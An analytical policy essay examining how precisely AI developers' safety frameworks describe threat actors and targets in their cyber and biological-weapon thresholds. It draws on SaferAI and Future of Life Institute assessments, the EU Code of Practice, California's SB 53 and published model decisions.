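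The evidence that developers agree on non-expert uplift is weak. The Forum writes that "almost all" current thresholds focus on models helping people with limited training close the gap with specialists. But in its table of six members' thresholds, accurate as of January 2026, only Microsoft and Amazon describe a human attacker. Amazon's attacker has an undergraduate understanding of offensive operations, so is not a complete non-expert. OpenAI later added "small organizations", which describes size rather than skill.

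One of the six entries in the table of thresholds, Anthropic's description of "Cyber Operations", wasn't yet a threshold. METR quotes Anthropic's policy of the time, in which the company says that the capability needs investigation and that the exact threshold is "not clear at present".

The frameworks agree more on autonomous attacks. OpenAI's Critical level describes a model that works without human intervention, and Meta's 2025 outcomes concerned attacks automated from start to finish. The wording may be more alike because a model can meet these thresholds regardless of who is using it.

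The Frontier Model Forum also writes that frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. It suggests that these attackers may gain less from the tools at first and pay more attention to international norms, but could also do the greatest harm. The generalization is fair for the Forum's six members, though Microsoft is an exception. One route to Microsoft's Critical level involves a "well-resourced and expert actor", which the Forum quotes in its own table.

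The report raises the question of how to compare giving a little help to a whole population of novices with giving a lot of help to one attacker. Developers haven't decided, and even precise wording wouldn't settle it, because a phrase such as "a moderately skilled actor" identifies the kind of person but not how many will use the model.

The Forum advises companies doing threat modelling to write detailed scenarios that specify the threat actor, vulnerabilities, techniques and likely impact, and to state their assumptions about attackers' capabilities, from novices to advanced persistent threat groups. This is good advice, but most of its members' published cyber thresholds don't follow it.

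Cyber thresholds often describe the target in more detail than the attacker, so the precision of those descriptions needs to be assessed too. OpenAI refers to "reasonably hardened" targets at one level and "hardened" ones at the next, while other developers mention patched systems or state-of-the-art security. A hospital might patch its servers promptly and require two-step logins but have no security staff. Some readers would call it reasonably hardened, while others would disagree because nobody is watching for an attack. The Forum acknowledges that companies have little agreement about what counts as best practice.

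A developer can define the target of a cyberattack precisely by building a fixed test network and publishing its defences, which is easier than finding a group of volunteers who all have moderate skill. Not describing the attacker is therefore more defensible for cyberattacks than for weapons, provided that the developer does define the target this precisely.

The amount of human involvement also needs a clear description. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold. The Preparedness Framework's threshold requires the model to find and exploit flaws "without human intervention", but the announcement describes a model that can do so "without a person guiding each step". If a person steps in twice during a long attack, the model could fit the announcement's description but not the framework's.

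## Whether tighter actor wording would change decisions

A disagreement between two readers about whether a chemist is "medium-skilled" matters only if the developer would treat a model differently under each reading, for example by releasing it under only one of them.

### The case for loose wording

Microsoft writes that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. When it sets a rating, it also considers the safeguards in the surrounding product and what people can already do with open-weight models. A rigid rule might require Microsoft to ignore some of that evidence.

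An exact definition can also leave out actors who turn out to matter. Suppose a company defines its actor as a biology graduate working alone, but its new model proves most useful to small groups of nurses. With a looser definition, an assessor could respond immediately instead of waiting for a revision. Few people have attempted a biological attack, so any definition is partly a guess. The FBI concluded that a government biodefence scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and most of the lower weapons thresholds exclude such a person.

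Meta withholds details of its threat scenarios for security reasons, and a similar argument applies to descriptions of threat actors. If a company announced that it had tested its model only for misuse by lone attackers with $5,000, a group with $500,000 would learn that the company had not checked what the model could do for them.

Precise commitments may also affect how staff judge risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al.) mentions the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. Employees who know that a particular result will delay a launch may focus on arguing that the model falls just below the threshold.

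A company could answer most of these objections by defining the people it tests separately from the people it guards against. It might write, "We will strengthen safeguards if the model gives this much help to biology graduates with $50,000, or if we find that it gives similar help to anyone else who could not make the weapon before." Outsiders could check the first half, and the second half would cover the nurses. The company could still be stricter than its definition, but no longer more lenient.

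Tighter wording wouldn't fully answer the worry about distorted judgement. Staff could still argue about a borderline result, but they would have to argue about the evidence rather than the meaning of "moderately skilled".

### Choosing a reading after the results

The main argument against loose wording is that it lets a developer choose an interpretation after seeing the results. Suppose a threshold requires "meaningful uplift" for "a moderately skilled actor" trying to make a known biological weapon. The developer tests its model with three groups that could each count as moderately skilled, but it hasn't said how many percentage points of uplift are meaningful. All numbers in this example are invented.

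| Volunteers | Measured uplift | If 5 points are meaningful | If 10 points are | If 15 points are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year biology students | 4 points | Below threshold | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| Biology graduates | 12 points | Crossed | Crossed | Below threshold |
| Chemists with doctorates | 7 points | Crossed | Below threshold | Below threshold |

The model crosses the threshold in three of the nine cells. A company that wants to release it can pick any of the other six without contradicting its framework, and outsiders couldn't prove the company wrong even if they saw every result.

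If the company named biology graduates as the actor, three cells would remain, and the model crosses the threshold in two of them. If it only set the cut-off at ten points, three cells would also remain, and the model crosses in one. The company has to define both the actor and the cut-off to get a single answer. Tighter actor wording would therefore remove a lot of the discretion, but a developer could still dispute the result if "meaningful" stayed vague.

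Random error makes a late choice more dangerous. Suppose that a model really does help all three groups enough to cross the threshold, and that each trial has an 80% chance of detecting this. A company that names one group in advance has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If it runs all three trials and relies on the most reassuring one, the chance is:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

This assumes that errors in the three trials are independent. Even at an honest company, staff who expect the model to be safe may find the reassuring group more realistic.

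There is no public evidence that a developer has chosen its threat actor in this way. That isn't very reassuring, because loose wording would make such evidence hard to find, but it doesn't justify accusing any developer of doing so.

There is better evidence that companies have made other parts of their thresholds vaguer. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber limits in xAI's draft framework, and that xAI left those limits out of the final version in August. The timing looks bad, although the draft's numbers were only examples and xAI may have had other reasons for dropping them.

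They also compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The company merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one without them. In the threshold for automated AI research, version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while version 3.0 refers to acceleration from "historical rates". Some of these changes may reflect better understanding, but Google DeepMind didn't explain them well enough for outsiders to tell.

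Without publishing its definition, a company could prevent a late choice by giving an independent evaluator a dated test plan before the trial begins. The evaluator could later confirm that the company had followed the plan. Microsoft already prepares risk models that prioritise particular threat actors, so this would take it little extra work.

### What outside assessments have measured

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. A firm promise scored higher than one hedged with "may" or "as appropriate".

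The scores range from Anthropic's 34% down to Cohere's 8%. They look poor partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that no AI company was likely to meet yet. It is more useful to compare the scores with what companies have already managed. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%.

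The researchers assessed only published frameworks, not companies' actual practices. They scored whether a framework included a process, regardless of its quality, so a company could score well with a threshold that was far too high. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

The table gives the results most relevant to threat actors for the eight frameworks in the weapons precision test. The last column covers whether testers try as hard as a real attacker would to draw out the model's abilities.

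| Developer | Risk modelling | Thresholds defined in words | Thresholds defined in numbers | Testing effort matches attackers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 5% | 25% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 11% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 41% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 15% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
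| xAI | 31% | 25% | 10% | 0% |

Meta led on risk modelling because it publishes threat scenarios and explains how it develops them. xAI came next because in 2025 it listed five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, though it has since removed them. Microsoft's score of 5% probably doesn't reflect the paragraph on risk models that it added in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues criticise thresholds that use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. No developer expressed the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. A company that hasn't decided how much risk is acceptable has no principled way to decide whether the threat actors in its threshold should be graduates or beginners.

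None of the 65 criteria assesses how precisely a framework describes the threat actor. The researchers' glossary says a threat scenario includes the type of actor, such as their skill level, but they don't score this separately. G42 scores half as much as Meta for thresholds defined in words, although G42's "only introductory biology experience" is much easier to interpret than Meta's "low or moderate skill". The study supports the general claim that frameworks are vague, but it can't show whether more precise descriptions of actors lead to better decisions.

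The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index similarly finds that companies have published fuller frameworks but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable.

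For the index, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Amazon and Microsoft were not among the nine. None of the indicators is specifically about actor wording. One covers human uplift trials, which require a company to choose what kind of person to recruit, but a company can run a careful trial without describing that kind of person in its framework.

The call for numbers could even distract from the need to define the actor. A threshold of "at least ten percentage points of uplift for low-skilled actors" contains a number, but an evaluator still would not know whether to recruit shopkeepers or students.

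### What the law requires

The EU and California have both made safety frameworks part of their AI regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice, which developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers and describe and justify them in their frameworks.

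The requirement that tiers be "measurable" gives developers some reason to replace vague actor phrases. If a tier depends on help to "malicious actors", it is hard to see how anyone could measure whether a model has reached it. But the Code doesn't require a framework to describe the threat actor, so a tier defined by a test score would be enough.

Two other requirements may have more effect. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. A company can't forecast this sensibly without deciding what the tier means, since the first model that can guide a biology student may arrive well before the first that can guide a shopkeeper. Signatories must also publish or supply a changelog with each update, describing how and why the framework has changed. A company that replaced "undergraduate" with "low-skilled" without recording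 it there would break its commitment.

The Code would also let a developer that worries about revealing too much give the EU's AI Office a detailed definition of its threat actor and publish a shorter one. Signatories notify the office of their frameworks, and the European Commission applies the AI Act's confidentiality rules to what they send. Regulators, but not the public, could then check the developer's decisions.

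California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but it doesn't require them to define a threat actor. A developer could comply with a threshold for "non-experts", or with one that doesn't mention people.

SB 53 makes a company's own words more important. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that helped biology graduates by ten points, a regulator could compare the promise with the trial results. A promise based on "meaningful uplift" for a "moderately skilled" person would be much harder to check.

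This could encourage developers to be vague. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise against a precise promise that isn't legally required and could lead to a fine. xAI removed its numeric limits six months after it adopted the California law's definition of a catastrophe, but nothing shows that it did so to avoid liability. Unlike penalties alone, requiring every large developer to define its threat actor would remove the advantage of staying vague.

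### Describing thieves and weapon makers

Developers also have to decide which attackers might steal a model's weights. They could describe both kinds of attacker with the same care, but the descriptions often differ.

| Developer | Who might steal the model | Who might make a known biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, High | "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | "medium-skilled actor" |
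| Google DeepMind | Attackers in RAND's classes | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| G42 | An individual or organisation, such as a state-sponsored, criminal or terrorist one | "an individual with only introductory biology experience" |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | "bad actor" |

Microsoft's description of thieves is more concrete than its description of weapon makers, because security staff can study how real cybercrime groups work. But "most" leaves unclear which groups Microsoft expects to stop, and an "insider" could be a receptionist or the engineer who runs the servers. Microsoft doesn't name any attackers for its Critical level, where it promises its strongest security.

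xAI's phrase excludes intelligence agencies but includes both a bored teenager and a large ransomware gang. A company can name its attackers without having good defences, too. xAI scored zero for its security measures in the SaferAI study because it gave no detail about them.

RAND's classes are much more precise than any of these phrases. Its OC3 class covers operations roughly as capable as ten experienced security professionals working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. RAND also defines less and more capable classes by skill, group size, time and money. Microsoft uses RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased models, so it can rely on these definitions without repeating them.

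The EU's Code also treats theft differently from misuse. It requires signatories to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors their protections should stop, and xAI has done so. The Code has no equivalent requirement for misuse thresholds. Regulators evidently thought it reasonable to ask companies to name attackers in at least one part of a framework.

Precise descriptions are easier to write for theft than for misuse. Companies have dealt with hackers for decades, and they can hire professionals to attack their systems without anyone getting hurt. Stelling and colleagues found a similar gap in safeguards, with a best score of 74% for security against theft and 40% for protection against misuse. They suggest that security teams could borrow established practices from other industries, while teams working on misuse had few to draw on.

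However, the difficulty of testing for misuse doesn't make the actor harder to describe. A developer could follow RAND's model and write "two people with biology degrees, $50,000, one year and no access to a professional laboratory". Amazon's later uplift study and Magic's cyber threshold already include similar details. Choosing the right numbers is harder, because there are few past attacks to base them on. An outside body could propose a small set of actor classes, as RAND did, and companies could adopt them or explain why they hadn't.

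Precise wording can also expose changes to a developer's security requirements. One week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Stelling and colleagues count this as an unjustified weakening, although Anthropic gave a reason in its changelog. Critics could dispute the change because the old policy had specified the insiders. The wording didn't stop the release, but it meant that Anthropic had to change its policy in public. If the policy had required protection only against "relevant threats", Anthropic could have made the same decision without revising the text.

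### Decisions that tighter wording might have changed

The next table considers five published decisions, assuming that the developer had defined its threat actor precisely before testing.

| Decision | Would a precise actor phrase have changed it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 | Probably not, because the phrase already has an anchor |
| Meta rated Muse Spark High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards | Possibly, but towards a lower rating |
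| Amazon found Nova 2.0 Lite below its overall CBRN threshold | Possibly, if the definition had included biology graduates |
| xAI called Grok 4.6 below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge | Impossible to tell without the thresholds |
| OpenAI found that Astra had met its Critical cyber threshold | No, because the threshold has no human actor |

Vague wording combined with a cautious rule can lead to stricter safeguards than a precise but permissive definition. Meta's High rating rested on what the company couldn't rule out. If Meta had defined "low or moderate skill" as no scientific training, it might have been able to rule out a contribution to the first scenario, which involves small cells. But the stricter safeguards depend on the company staying cautious, which competition may make harder.

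Tighter actor wording would probably have affected Amazon's safeguards less than its verdict, because the company strengthened its filters anyway after finding uplift for radiological attacks. For xAI, defining the actor would be of little use until the company also published a threshold.

On this evidence, tighter wording would have changed few of the decisions made so far. It would have done more to help outsiders check them. Amazon's decision is the only clear candidate for a stricter result, though nobody has shown that graduates would have gained more than the participants did.

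Wording also matters most when a model is useful to some of the people an actor description might cover but not to others. Before that, the model can't help anyone, so every definition leads to the same decision. Once the model can guide a shopkeeper through the whole task, the choice of definition for a beginner or graduate should no longer affect the decision. Anthropic may already have passed through the period in between for its lower threshold. Developers with less capable models, and all developers at their higher thresholds for novel weapons, may still have time to define the actor before they know which definition would suit them.
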